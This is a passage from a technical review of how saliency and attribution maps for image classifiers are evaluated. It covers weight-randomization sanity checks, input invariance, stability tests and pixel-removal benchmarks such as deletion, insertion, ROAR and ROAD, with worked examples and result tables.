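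Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each of them a score of exactly zero for any network, so any two maps of the same digit agree on most pixels. Sundararajan and Taly show that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half of their positions. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. Even the remaining correlation is little evidence about the network, because multiplying the same digit by two lists of random numbers gives an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation went to zero.

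The fuller study by Adebayo and colleagues reports results with and without signs, so the two sides no longer disagree much about the numbers. The remaining problem is how the maps are displayed. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at the pictures rather than the scores, and that a careless picture can lose information. Software that colours pixels by absolute value discards the signs, which are the part of the map that responds to the network.

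Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of multiplying by the difference between the image and the baseline, a factor that does not depend on the model's weights. Without this factor, the maps for an Inception network looked random from the third scrambled layer on, and their SSIM with the original was only about half as high as with it. These results come from just ten images, but they are consistent with the factor being independent of the weights.

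The same researchers tested BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Here the maps changed at once, with or without the multiplication. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the software adds up the scores over the list, so positive and negative scores tend to cancel. The same formula can therefore fail the test on photographs and pass it on text.

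Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at maps both with and without the factor. This seems better than dropping the factor, because integrated gradients would lose completeness without it. But because of the factor, an object's outline in a map that includes it is not evidence that the network recognised the object.

### When similar maps are both right

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) raises a more basic objection to tests that scramble the model. The maps for a trained network and a random one could look alike and both be correct. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network has to use it and a random network may respond to it too. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of the problem, because many show a single object near the centre.

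In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld propose comparing the maps over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the map of image $x$ for model $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The weights are the probabilities that an image like $x$ comes from each task. The original test is the special case that includes only ordinary tasks.

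They then designed tasks for which the trained and random networks should have different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of about 50% of the digits, and the network had to detect the deletion. In another, a rectangle or circle sometimes appeared beside the digit, and one network had to name the digit while a second had to identify the added shape. For a third task, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. The network for this task was right about 77% of the time. On all these tasks, guided backpropagation maps for the trained network clearly differed from those for the random one. In the espresso and baboon example, the trained network's map marked only the espresso, while the random network's map marked both.

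The evidence consists of example maps, not similarity scores, but it is enough to refute the idea that guided backpropagation maps never depend on the model. It also fits the earlier theory by Nie, Zhang and Patel that a guided map redraws the patterns a network's filters let through, since training a network to disregard half of the picture can change those patterns. On an ordinary photograph, however, a user still can't tell from a guided map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the revised test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient or guided backpropagation, since both pass, and that it may be too easy to be of much use.

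### What a half-scrambled network keeps

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules do badly in tests that scramble the model's weights, but they beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in removal tests. Several of the researchers helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the answer, but readers can check their arguments independently.

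Cascading randomisation scrambles the network from the top down, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. The network can be written as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ the scrambled upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a patch of the image, $f$ can't either, whatever $g$ is, so a correct map has to leave that patch blank before and after the scrambling. When Binder and colleagues scrambled VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, the LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course, and left the lake and the grass mostly blank.

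Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay important. Suppose that two equally large groups of units feed into a scrambled unit, and that every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. Binder and colleagues proved that if the first group's total contribution is positive, the chance that random weights give the second group a larger contribution is at most about 3%. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. After the researchers scrambled one layer near the top of ResNet-34, which has such connections, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original ones, so it was correct for the attribution map to stay similar too.

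*FedXCrop* (2026) applied the test to a network that detects diseases in photographs of apple leaves and other crops. For Grad-CAM, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 after randomizing the classifier layer and 0.18 after randomizing the whole network. For SmoothGrad, it was 0.75 after the first step and 0.81 after the second, and fell to 0.32 only after the third. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test and that its good record at pointing to lesions should be treated with caution. A milder reading is possible, because the correlation stayed high only while most of the lower layers still had their trained weights.

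That excuse doesn't cover every case. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between SplitLRP's maps before and after scrambling the last three layers of VGG-16. It attributes this to the method multiplying many matrices without negative entries, whose products grow explosively. Sixt and colleagues had found that products of this kind make a map ignore the later layers. The excuse also doesn't apply to networks in which no trained weights remain. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) scrambled all the weights of ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches, and the maps from one LRP variant still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals.

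*Playing the Network Backward* treats a backward pass as a collection of weighted paths from the output to the pixels, and measures how far the distribution of paths moves when the model's weights change. This distance rose sharply from the first scrambled layer on, even where the maps remained similar. Summing the paths into one score per pixel had hidden the change. The measurement is useful for people who design attribution methods, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the heatmap, and the paper acknowledges that the maps still fail the test.

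### Noise passes the test

The other objection of Binder and colleagues concerns the similarity measures. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two pictures of random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is close to zero as well. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference. Gradient maps of deep networks look a lot like noise, so some of the gradient's success in the test may come from speckle and not from any dependence on what the network learned.

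Other measures err in the opposite direction. For maps without negative scores, cosine similarity can stay high even when everything of interest has changed. For example, two maps with pixel scores of (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity above 0.99, although the order of the pixels is reversed. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) found this problem with the built-in maps of a medical image classifier. After full scrambling, the cosine similarity was 0.963, but the rank correlation was negative and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The method would have failed badly on cosine similarity alone, but it passed on the other two measures.

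Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether scrambling affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. The evidence supports them, because lower similarity after scrambling could mean that a map depends more on the weights, that it is noisier, or that the researchers chose a measure that favors it. Results are even harder to compare between studies that scramble different things. For instance, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scrambled ten randomly chosen layers instead of working down from the top, and in a separate test shuffled the pixels of the image.

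### Two revised versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. To reduce noise in the maps, their smooth version adds random noise to an image 50 times and averages the resulting maps before comparing the trained network with the scrambled one. They also scrambled from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers could not pass on their patterns. Under this version, Gradient and SmoothGrad maps looked considerably less sensitive to scrambling, while guided backpropagation changed little. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. Noise explains part of the gap, but most of it remains. A drawback of averaging is that the test no longer evaluates the noisy map that a user would see.

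The efficient version gives up comparing maps altogether. A network with random weights has nothing definite to explain, so its map should be more disorderly than the original. To measure disorder, Hedström and colleagues sort the pixel scores of a map $e$ into bins and calculate the entropy of the resulting histogram:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. If $\hat e$ is the map after all the weights are random, the test score is the relative rise in entropy:

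$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Suppose there are four bins, and the original map has half of its pixels in the first, a quarter in the second and an eighth in each of the others. Its entropy is 1.75 bits. If scrambling the model spreads the pixels evenly over the bins, the entropy rises to 2 bits and the score is $0.25/1.75$, or about 0.14. An edge detector would score zero because its output never changes. Random dots would also score about zero because their entropy stays about the same.

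The new score changed the rankings a good deal. Guided backpropagation, the most prominent failure of the original test, came out ahead of the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best on all four combinations of network and data. In some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below random dots, which suggests that the efficient version has faults of its own. One is that its formula uses a histogram, which doesn't record where the pixels are. If a map's highlights all moved from the dog to the sofa, its entropy could stay the same, giving a score of zero.

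Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the original test and the two new versions on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines how steady a test's results are under minor disturbances and how much they change under severe ones. One of the two new versions scored highest in all 16 settings, but often by very little. In one setting, the three scores were 0.651, 0.650 and 0.649. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 overall, and neither new version exceeded 0.74. All the attribution methods they examined responded to scrambling to some degree, so all of them passed in the pass-or-fail sense that Binder and colleagues recommend.

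### Changes that should not matter

For the opposite demand, researchers need a change to the image that makes no difference to the model. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, constructed one that provably makes none. They added a fixed amount $m$ to every image and adjusted the biases in the first layer of the network to cancel it:

$$w^\top(x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

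The new network has the same weights as the old one, and its output for each shifted image is the same as the old network's output for the original. The researchers argue that the map should also be the same, a requirement they call input invariance.

With gradient times input, shifting the brightness scale can make the same pixel count against the output instead of for it. Suppose a one-pixel model computes $2x$, where $x$ is brightness on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A grey pixel with a value of 0.5 gives an output of 1. If the scale is shifted so that black is −1 and white is 0, the pixel's value becomes −0.5, and a model adjusted to compute $2x + 2$ still outputs 1. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second.

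Kindermans and colleagues made this shift for a network that recognised 98.3% of MNIST digits. The maps from the gradient and guided backpropagation stayed the same, but those from gradient times input and a basic form of LRP changed. The maps from integrated gradients changed when the baseline was all zeros, but not when every baseline pixel had the darkest value in the data. When they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, integrated gradients failed with both baselines, and the checkerboard appeared in the map. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it averaged. PatternAttribution passed each time because it uses the covariance of the data, which doesn't change when every image shifts by the same amount.

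Integrated gradients fail this test when the user shifts the images but leaves the baseline at zero. Zero then means white instead of black, so the two maps compare the digit with different references and should differ. If the user shifts the baseline along with the images, the map stays the same. For the checkerboard data, this means adding the checkerboard to the black baseline. The failure therefore comes from a careless choice of baseline, but that mistake still matters because software often rescales pixel values before an image reaches the network. Someone who controls the model or its inputs can also deliberately manipulate maps so that they mislead while the predictions stay the same.

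Guided backpropagation passed this test easily, partly because its maps respond to so little. It did badly before for the same reason.

### Everyday changes to a photograph

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested changes that a real camera or website might cause. They rotated images by 15 degrees, shifted them sideways by 20 pixels, brightened them by 50%, added noise, or compressed them heavily as JPEG files. They applied these changes to about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, and computed about 6.4 million maps using four networks and four attribution methods.

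Their main innovation is to compare maps only when the network's top class stays the same. If rotating a picture changes the network's answer from "wolf" to "husky", the map ought to change too, and counting this against the attribution method would be unfair. For the remaining pairs, they averaged three numbers: SSIM, a rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the overlap between the 100 highest-scoring entries of each map. The averages for ImageNet were as follows.

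| Method | SSIM | Rank agreement | Top-100 overlap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

GradientSHAP is a version of SHAP that uses gradients. The four methods ranked in the same order on all three collections. Unrelated maps score 0.5 on the rescaled measure, so by the study's formula, integrated gradients' score of 0.603 corresponds to an ordinary rank correlation of only about 0.21. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of network, since the average gap between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients was 0.21, while the largest difference between networks for a single method was 0.09. Grad-CAM probably leads largely because its coarse grid, often 7 by 7 cells, blurs small changes before they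 reach the map. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar offer the same explanation.

The test compares the map of a rotated photograph with the map of the original pixel by pixel, apparently without rotating it back first. A map that correctly followed a dog's head to its new position would therefore score lower. This may partly explain why rotations and shifts were found to disturb maps more than noise or brightness changes (0.497 against 0.557 overall).

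The filter also removed most of the data. On average, it kept only 0.1% of predictions after the sideways shift, 0.8% after the change in brightness and 1.0% after compression, compared with 31% after rotation and 35% after noise. One reason is that the researchers did not retrain the networks for CIFAR-10 or COCO. For COCO they replaced the final layer with a new 80-class layer, so without retraining the predicted classes would have been close to arbitrary. Grad-CAM still scored 0.671 on COCO, which suggests that a map can be stable even when the decision it explains is not meaningful.

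The reported survival rates are also inconsistent. The study gives an average of 63% for ImageNet, but even the highest rates it lists for each of the five changes average only 41%. The filter is still a good idea, and earlier stability scores computed without one probably reflected changes in the prediction as well as changes in the map. The study's ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than its exact scores.

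### A map that never changes

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar stress that stability is not faithfulness. For example, a method could ignore both the model and the image and always return the same map, a bright spot in the middle that fades towards the edges. People would often find this map plausible, because many photographs have their subject near the centre. Rotating, brightening or compressing the photograph would not change the map, so the SSIM, rank agreement and overlap would all be 1. The overall score would also be 1, compared with 0.722 for Grad-CAM. The method would also satisfy input invariance.

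The constant map fails a randomisation test because scrambling the weights doesn't change it. Random dots, drawn afresh each time, pass the original randomisation test but fail every test of stability. Sarpong and Commey describe the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, and a method can be unsound even if it also passes a stability test. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and colour the pixels with the output, without ever looking at the image. The map would pass both kinds of test, because scrambling any layer would change it completely and changing the image wouldn't affect it.

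## Tests that remove pixels

A removal test replaces the pixels a map highlights and measures how fast the network's output falls. It would catch a randomly generated map, because replacing the pixels that map highlights should lower the output no faster than replacing pixels chosen at random. Of the tests that work on an ordinary trained network, this one comes closest to checking which pixels the network relies on. But networks are rarely trained on images with missing pixels, and the results depend heavily on what replaces them.

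### Deletion and insertion curves

The basic procedure, also known as pixel flipping, starts by sorting the pixels from the highest score to the lowest. The tester replaces the first few per cent with a fill value, such as black, the mean colour of the training images or a blurred copy of the picture, and records the probability that the model now gives to the class. This continues until none of the original image is left. If $M^{(k)}$ is 1 at the top $k$ pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $x_0$ is the fill image, the damaged image at step $k$ is

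$$x^{(k)} = x \odot (1 - M^{(k)}) + x_0 \odot M^{(k)}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Plotting the probability against the share of pixels removed gives the deletion curve. As in the breast MRI experiment by Poolpol and colleagues, a small area under the curve counts in a map's favour.

Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the intact image and 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels are gone. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

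$$0.25 \times (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30$$

where the numbers in brackets are the average heights of the four segments. Now the tester repeats the removal with the same map but takes the least relevant pixels first, and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The area is 0.55. The difference of 0.25 between the two orders is easier to interpret than either area, because each area also depends on how confident the model was to begin with and how quickly it fails under any kind of damage. For a random order the difference should be about zero.

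An insertion curve starts from the fill image and puts the original pixels back, most relevant first, so a large area under the curve is good. With the same fill, insertion produces the same images as deleting the least relevant pixels first, but in reverse order. In the example, putting back the top quarter gives the image that remains after deleting the bottom three quarters, so the probability is 0.3 and the insertion area is again 0.55. The two tests give different information only if they use different fills, as they often do.

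Both curves depend only on the order of the pixels. Doubling or squaring every positive score leaves the result unchanged, so these tests can't check whether the sizes of the scores mean anything, and they don't reward a property like completeness. The tester also has to decide what to do with negative scores. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) discard them in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*. Kakati and Puhan (2026) sort by absolute size in *MambaLIFT*, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class is removed early. Removing it should raise the output, so a signed map can score worse for correctly marking that pixel as negative.

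Two related scores, average drop and increase in confidence, are computed without sorting the pixels. Both involve scaling the map to run from 0 to 1 and multiplying the image by it. Average drop is the percentage by which the class score then falls, and increase in confidence is the share of images for which it rises. A map that is 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect average drop of 0%, so average drop favours broad maps.

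### The trouble with damaged images

Painting a third of the pixels grey in a photograph of a horse produces an image unlike anything in the training data. If the network's confidence then falls, the cause may be the loss of the horse or the network's poor response to grey specks. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) raise this objection to fills such as blur and random colours, because the result depends on how the classifier responds to images outside its training distribution.

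Removing pixels damages the image differently for each map, which can bias comparisons between maps. Removing the pixels highlighted by a gradient map leaves thousands of isolated holes across the picture, while doing the same with a Grad-CAM map cuts out one or two blobs. A network that is sensitive to speckle will lose confidence quickly under the first kind of damage, so the gradient map will get a good deletion score even if the pixels it highlights contain nothing important.

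Deletion is probably more exposed to this than insertion. Chang and colleagues searched for the smallest region whose replacement lowers a class's score, and separately for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is replaced. The first search produced more artifacts, especially with a mean-colour fill. They suggest this is because an ImageNet classifier has 999 other classes, so there are many ways to push an image towards one of them, which adversarial examples also exploit. Raising the probability of one particular class by accident is much harder.

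Every simple fill also fails in some cases. Filling with black leaves a black cat unchanged, and blurring keeps the colours and rough shapes, which may be enough for the network to classify the image. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) therefore mixes a blurred copy of the image with a heavily distorted one when searching for a small set of pixels that preserves a model's output. It calls those pixels sufficient only within that mixture.

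Even a perfect fill would not solve the problem of duplicates. If a photograph shows two sheep and the network needs only one, deleting the first sheep changes nothing, so a correct map gets a poor deletion score until the second sheep is deleted too. The same map gets a good insertion score, because one sheep is enough to restore the network's answer. A conflict between the two scores can therefore come from how the model uses duplicates, as well as from a fault in the test.

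### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed one repair, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They rank the pixels of each image using an attribution map and replace the top share with an uninformative value. They then train a new network on the damaged images, so that such images are normal to it, and measure its accuracy. If accuracy drops a lot, the missing pixels held information that the new network could not find elsewhere. On artificial data with known informative inputs, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed, when the informative ones began to disappear.

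Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every combination of method and removal level, to average out random variation between training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used three repeats, eight methods and five levels, for a total of 120 training runs. It used the small photographs of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have required too much computation.

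Another study on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), found that with integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for deep networks), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. With Grad-CAM and several other methods, it fell much sooner.

ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the maps, so the result for integrated gradients is less damaging than it looks. For the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a faithful map would mark the tag. ROAR would then paint over the tag in every photograph and train a new classifier, which would probably learn from the horses instead. Its accuracy would hardly change, so the map would fail the test. ROAR measures whether the highlighted pixels hold information about the label that the rest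 of the image lacks, which is useful to know about a dataset but doesn't show whether a map is faithful to a particular model. Hooker and colleagues also note that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant input is removed.

ROAR also seems to favour blurry maps. In the 2021 study, Grad-CAM did slightly better than the study's own method, which the researchers suspected was because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth. When they smoothed their own maps, the scores became similar. Smoothing can't add information about the model, according to the data processing inequality. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) starts from that inequality and reports a persistent bias towards blurriness. A likely cause is that a new network can predict an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours but can't predict a missing blob. Smoothing may also average away noise in the scores and so make a map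 a better guide to which regions matter, but a test that can't separate the two effects isn't much use for comparing a sharp method with a smooth one.

### Filling the gap from its neighbours

Retraining creates a further problem, because the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a map outlines a goose perfectly and the tester paints the outlined area grey, the image still contains a grey silhouette of a goose. A more precise map leaves a clearer silhouette. A new network can learn to recognise these silhouettes and remain accurate even though every pixel of the goose has gone.

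ROAD, short for "remove and debias", is a removal test that Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022 to reduce this leak without retraining. It hides the holes by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Where the neighbours are missing too, the software solves for all the missing pixels together. In a row of four pixels with brightness 10, unknown, unknown and 40, each unknown must be the average of the pixels beside it:

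$$a = \frac{10 + b}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{a + 40}{2}$$

The solution is $a = 20$ and $b = 30$, which gives a smooth ramp with no visible edge. A whole image produces a large system of equations, but each equation involves only a few pixels, so solving the system takes far less computation than training a network.

The drawback of the smooth fill is that it removes almost no information when only one pixel is missing, because the average of the neighbours is nearly always close to the true value. A speckled map can therefore mark exactly the right pixels, and removing them will still have little effect on the output. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the blurriness bias in ROAD as well as in ROAR.

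### Filling the gap with a generated patch

Chang and colleagues replaced the missing region with a patch from a generative model, which had learned to complete photographs. Ideally, the tester would average the classifier's output over everything that could plausibly have been there. If $r$ is the missing region and $x_{\setminus r}$ is the rest of the image, this average is

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_r, x_{\setminus r})\,\big]$$

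The generative model samples $x_r$. Its patches continue the surrounding texture, so the completed picture looks much more like a photograph than a picture with a grey or blurred hole does.

Chang and colleagues used this generative fill both to make maps and to test them. For the test, they took 1,533 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet had classified correctly, removed pixels in the order each map ranked them and filled the gaps with the generative model. They then counted how many pixels they had to remove to lower the class score by a given amount. Maps made with strong generative fills required the fewest. They acknowledge that their best method may have been better suited to the test, since both used the same generator. They also note that maps made with a weaker generator, or with a simple average of the surrounding pixels, beat maps made with blur or random colours. But these fills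 also use the surrounding context, as the test does, so they may share part of the same advantage.

A good generator can also change what the test measures. If the middle of a horse is removed, the generator may reconstruct it from the head and legs. The classifier's output then stays the same, although the classifier may have relied heavily on the removed part. Like ROAR, this test gives most weight to pixels whose content can't be guessed from the rest of the image.

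### Whether the scores agree

Because the test has so many versions, it matters whether they rank methods in the same order. Vandersmissen and Oramas applied eight attribution methods to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet validation photographs and scored each with several tests. The eight included methods already described, along with RISE, which averages the network's responses to many randomly masked copies of the image, adaSISE, which takes its masks from the network's feature maps, and TAME, which trains a small attention module to produce the attribution map. The rows below are sorted by deletion score.

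| Method | Deletion (low is good) | ROAD (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Average drop (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.059 | 0.292 | 0.500 | 96.9% |
| LRP | 0.071 | 0.199 | 0.603 | 66.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.088 | 0.238 | 0.501 | 94.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.101 | 0.447 | 0.387 | 97.0% |
| adaSISE | 0.129 | 0.166 | 0.635 | 47.1% |
| RISE | 0.134 | 0.170 | 0.642 | 14.0% |
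| Grad-CAM | 0.169 | 0.201 | 0.616 | 15.0% |
| TAME | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.611 | 27.5% |

Of the eight methods, integrated gradients ranks first on deletion and seventh on both ROAD and insertion. The rank correlation between deletion and insertion is −0.62, so a method that does well on one tends to do badly on the other. The correlation between deletion and ROAD is −0.33, which is more surprising because both remove the most relevant pixels first and differ mainly in how they fill the gaps. Deletion used a uniform value and ROAD an average of the neighbours. One would expect this if much of the speckled maps' deletion score came from the speckle.

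ROAD and insertion agree well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but this doesn't show that they are right and deletion is wrong, because both may favour smooth maps. The average drop is consistent with this, at about 15% for RISE and Grad-CAM, whose maps are broad, and above 94% for integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and occlusion. Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude that the scores lack coherence and that properties of the maps, such as sparsity, can affect the scores significantly.

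They borrowed two checks from Tomsett and colleagues, who applied ideas from psychological testing to these scores in 2020. The first tests whether a score gives consistent results under different settings, such as another fill value. The second tests whether two scores meant to measure the same quality agree about individual maps. Tomsett and colleagues found that the scores could be unreliable in both ways and warned against trusting method rankings based on them. The averages in the table also suggest that the scores can be unreliable.

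### Training a method on the score

Deletion and insertion remain the usual tests in 2026, and some methods are now trained to score well on them. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained a network called AHA to produce maps with a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. Sorting has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged and occasionally changes it abruptly. They replaced the sort with a soft version in which each region belongs partly to several ranks, so training can adjust its position gradually.

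They write that training on single pixels would let AHA exploit fine-grained artifacts that target weaknesses of the particular architecture. A map could then get an excellent score by highlighting the specks that confuse the network most. To avoid this, they sorted patches rather than pixels, kept changing the size and position of the patches, and penalised isolated peaks.

On the transformer ViT-B/16 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, AHA had a deletion area of 0.138 and an insertion area of 0.611, averaged over black, mean-colour and blurred fills. TIS, which drops patches from the transformer's input, was the best competing method on both scores, with 0.142 and 0.638. After three extra training steps on each test image, AHA reached 0.122 and 0.649 and led on both.

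Since AHA is trained on these scores, its lead mainly shows that the training worked. Schinagl and colleagues recognised this problem and also tested AHA on scores it had not been trained on. On a set of 5,000 images, using black for deletion and blur for insertion, the gap between insertion and deletion was 0.716 for AHA without the extra steps and 0.565 for TIS. With ROAD on the same images, the gap between the two orders of removal was 0.555 for AHA and 0.543 for TIS, so AHA's lead fell from 0.151 to 0.012. On another score, which takes the sizes of the attributions into account, AHA came second to MDA, a slower method that optimises each map separately.

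They also used AHA maps made for one network to explain another. Maps from a version trained for ViT-B/32 had a gap of 0.650 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.624 for MDA maps optimised for ViT-B/16 itself. Schinagl and colleagues treat this as useful transfer, since accurate networks probably rely on much the same parts of an object. That is plausible, but it also means a map can do very well in these tests while containing little that is specific to the model it is supposed to explain. AHA builds its maps from the features of DINOv3, a separate pretrained vision model, and these features could help it find the main object whatever the classifier does.

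Training a map on the score is a good way to find which patches to grey out to change a model's answer, and AHA's results on held-out images show that such a map generalises. But these results are not independent evidence that the map shows what the model used on the intact photograph.

### Changing the fill to check a result

Kakati and Puhan compared their method, MambaLIFT, with an LRP variant called MambaLRP and several older methods on VMamba, an image network that reads a picture as four sequences running in different directions. Their score was the area for least-relevant-first removal minus the area for most-relevant-first removal. It can exceed 1 because they measured it on the network's raw class score rather than its probability. They chose mean colour in advance as the main fill, tuned the settings on 1,000 images and ran the final comparison on 1,000 others.

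On the smaller of two VMamba networks, MambaLIFT scored 4.16, MambaLRP 3.88 and a random map 0.01. On the larger, they scored 3.81, 3.72 and 0.01. Gradient times input scored barely above random on the smaller network and slightly below it on the larger. Integrated gradients scored 0.42 on the smaller network with a mean-colour baseline and 2.54 with random-noise baselines, a difference several times larger than that between MambaLIFT and MambaLRP.

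Kakati and Puhan then kept the same maps but replaced pixels with a blurred copy of the image instead of the mean colour. MambaLIFT's clear lead disappeared. On the smaller network, the 95% confidence interval for its advantage ran from 0.003 to 0.118, which met only their criterion for being no worse than MambaLRP. On the larger network, the two methods were equivalent within a preset margin of 0.10. Kakati and Puhan had tuned both methods with the mean-colour test, so part of the original lead may come from settings that suited that fill. Using separate images for the final test doesn't protect against this, because the fill was the same. The larger result, that both methods are far better than a random map, is much safer. Under mean colour, each had a positive score on more than 99% of the images.

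### Choosing between deletion and insertion

Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, built a removal benchmark for segmentation networks, which label every pixel with a class. Let $s$ be the average probability that the network gives to a class, say "boat", inside the true outline of the boat. The tester replaces the 20% of pixels inside the outline that the map scores highest with a mean value and records the relative fall in $s$, then does the same for the top 20% outside the outline. The leakage is the outside fall divided by the inside fall. If $s$ falls from 0.80 to 0.40 when the inside pixels are replaced and from 0.80 to 0.72 when the outside pixels are replaced, the relative falls are 0.5 and 0.1, and the leakage is 0.2.

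If a network relies on the water around a boat, as the Fisher vector classifier did, a faithful map raises the leakage, yet the benchmark counts high leakage as a fault. The fall inside the outline measures faithfulness better than the ratio does.

The method with the best deletion results masks squares of a grid and records the fall in $s$, which is almost the same operation as the deletion test. Sakib and colleagues combined those maps with gradients in their own method. It beat the two gradient-only methods on deletion in every run that compared them, but one of the gradient-only methods scored best on insertion. They concluded that insertion tends to favour broader maps and did not rank the methods by it alone.

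Mandal, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, faced the same conflict and made the opposite choice. They trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs, with 99.5% accuracy, and wanted to show that it relied on the diseased tissue and not the background. They tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant with more compact maps, against a random order of pixels. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, two of the same researchers, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), ran the same tests on a network that recognises hand signs.

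| Task | Map | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Average drop (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant disease | Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 | 41.5% |
| Plant disease | Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 | 61.6% |
| Plant disease | Random | 0.225 | 0.902 | not reported |
| Hand signs | Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |
| Hand signs | Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |
| Hand signs | Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | not reported |

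For hand signs, both maps clearly beat the random order on deletion and insertion. For plant disease, they beat it by 0.02 to 0.03 on insertion but lost to it by more than 0.11 on deletion. Mandal and colleagues explain the loss by noting that a leaf fills most of the picture, so the evidence is spread widely and removing one region leaves plenty behind. They call insertion and average drop more informative for such images and write that both favour the maps over the random order. However, they report no average drop for the random order, so their figures support this claim only for insertion. The insertion lead of 0.02 to 0.03 is also weak evidence, because the random order was tested on 50 images and the maps on 200.

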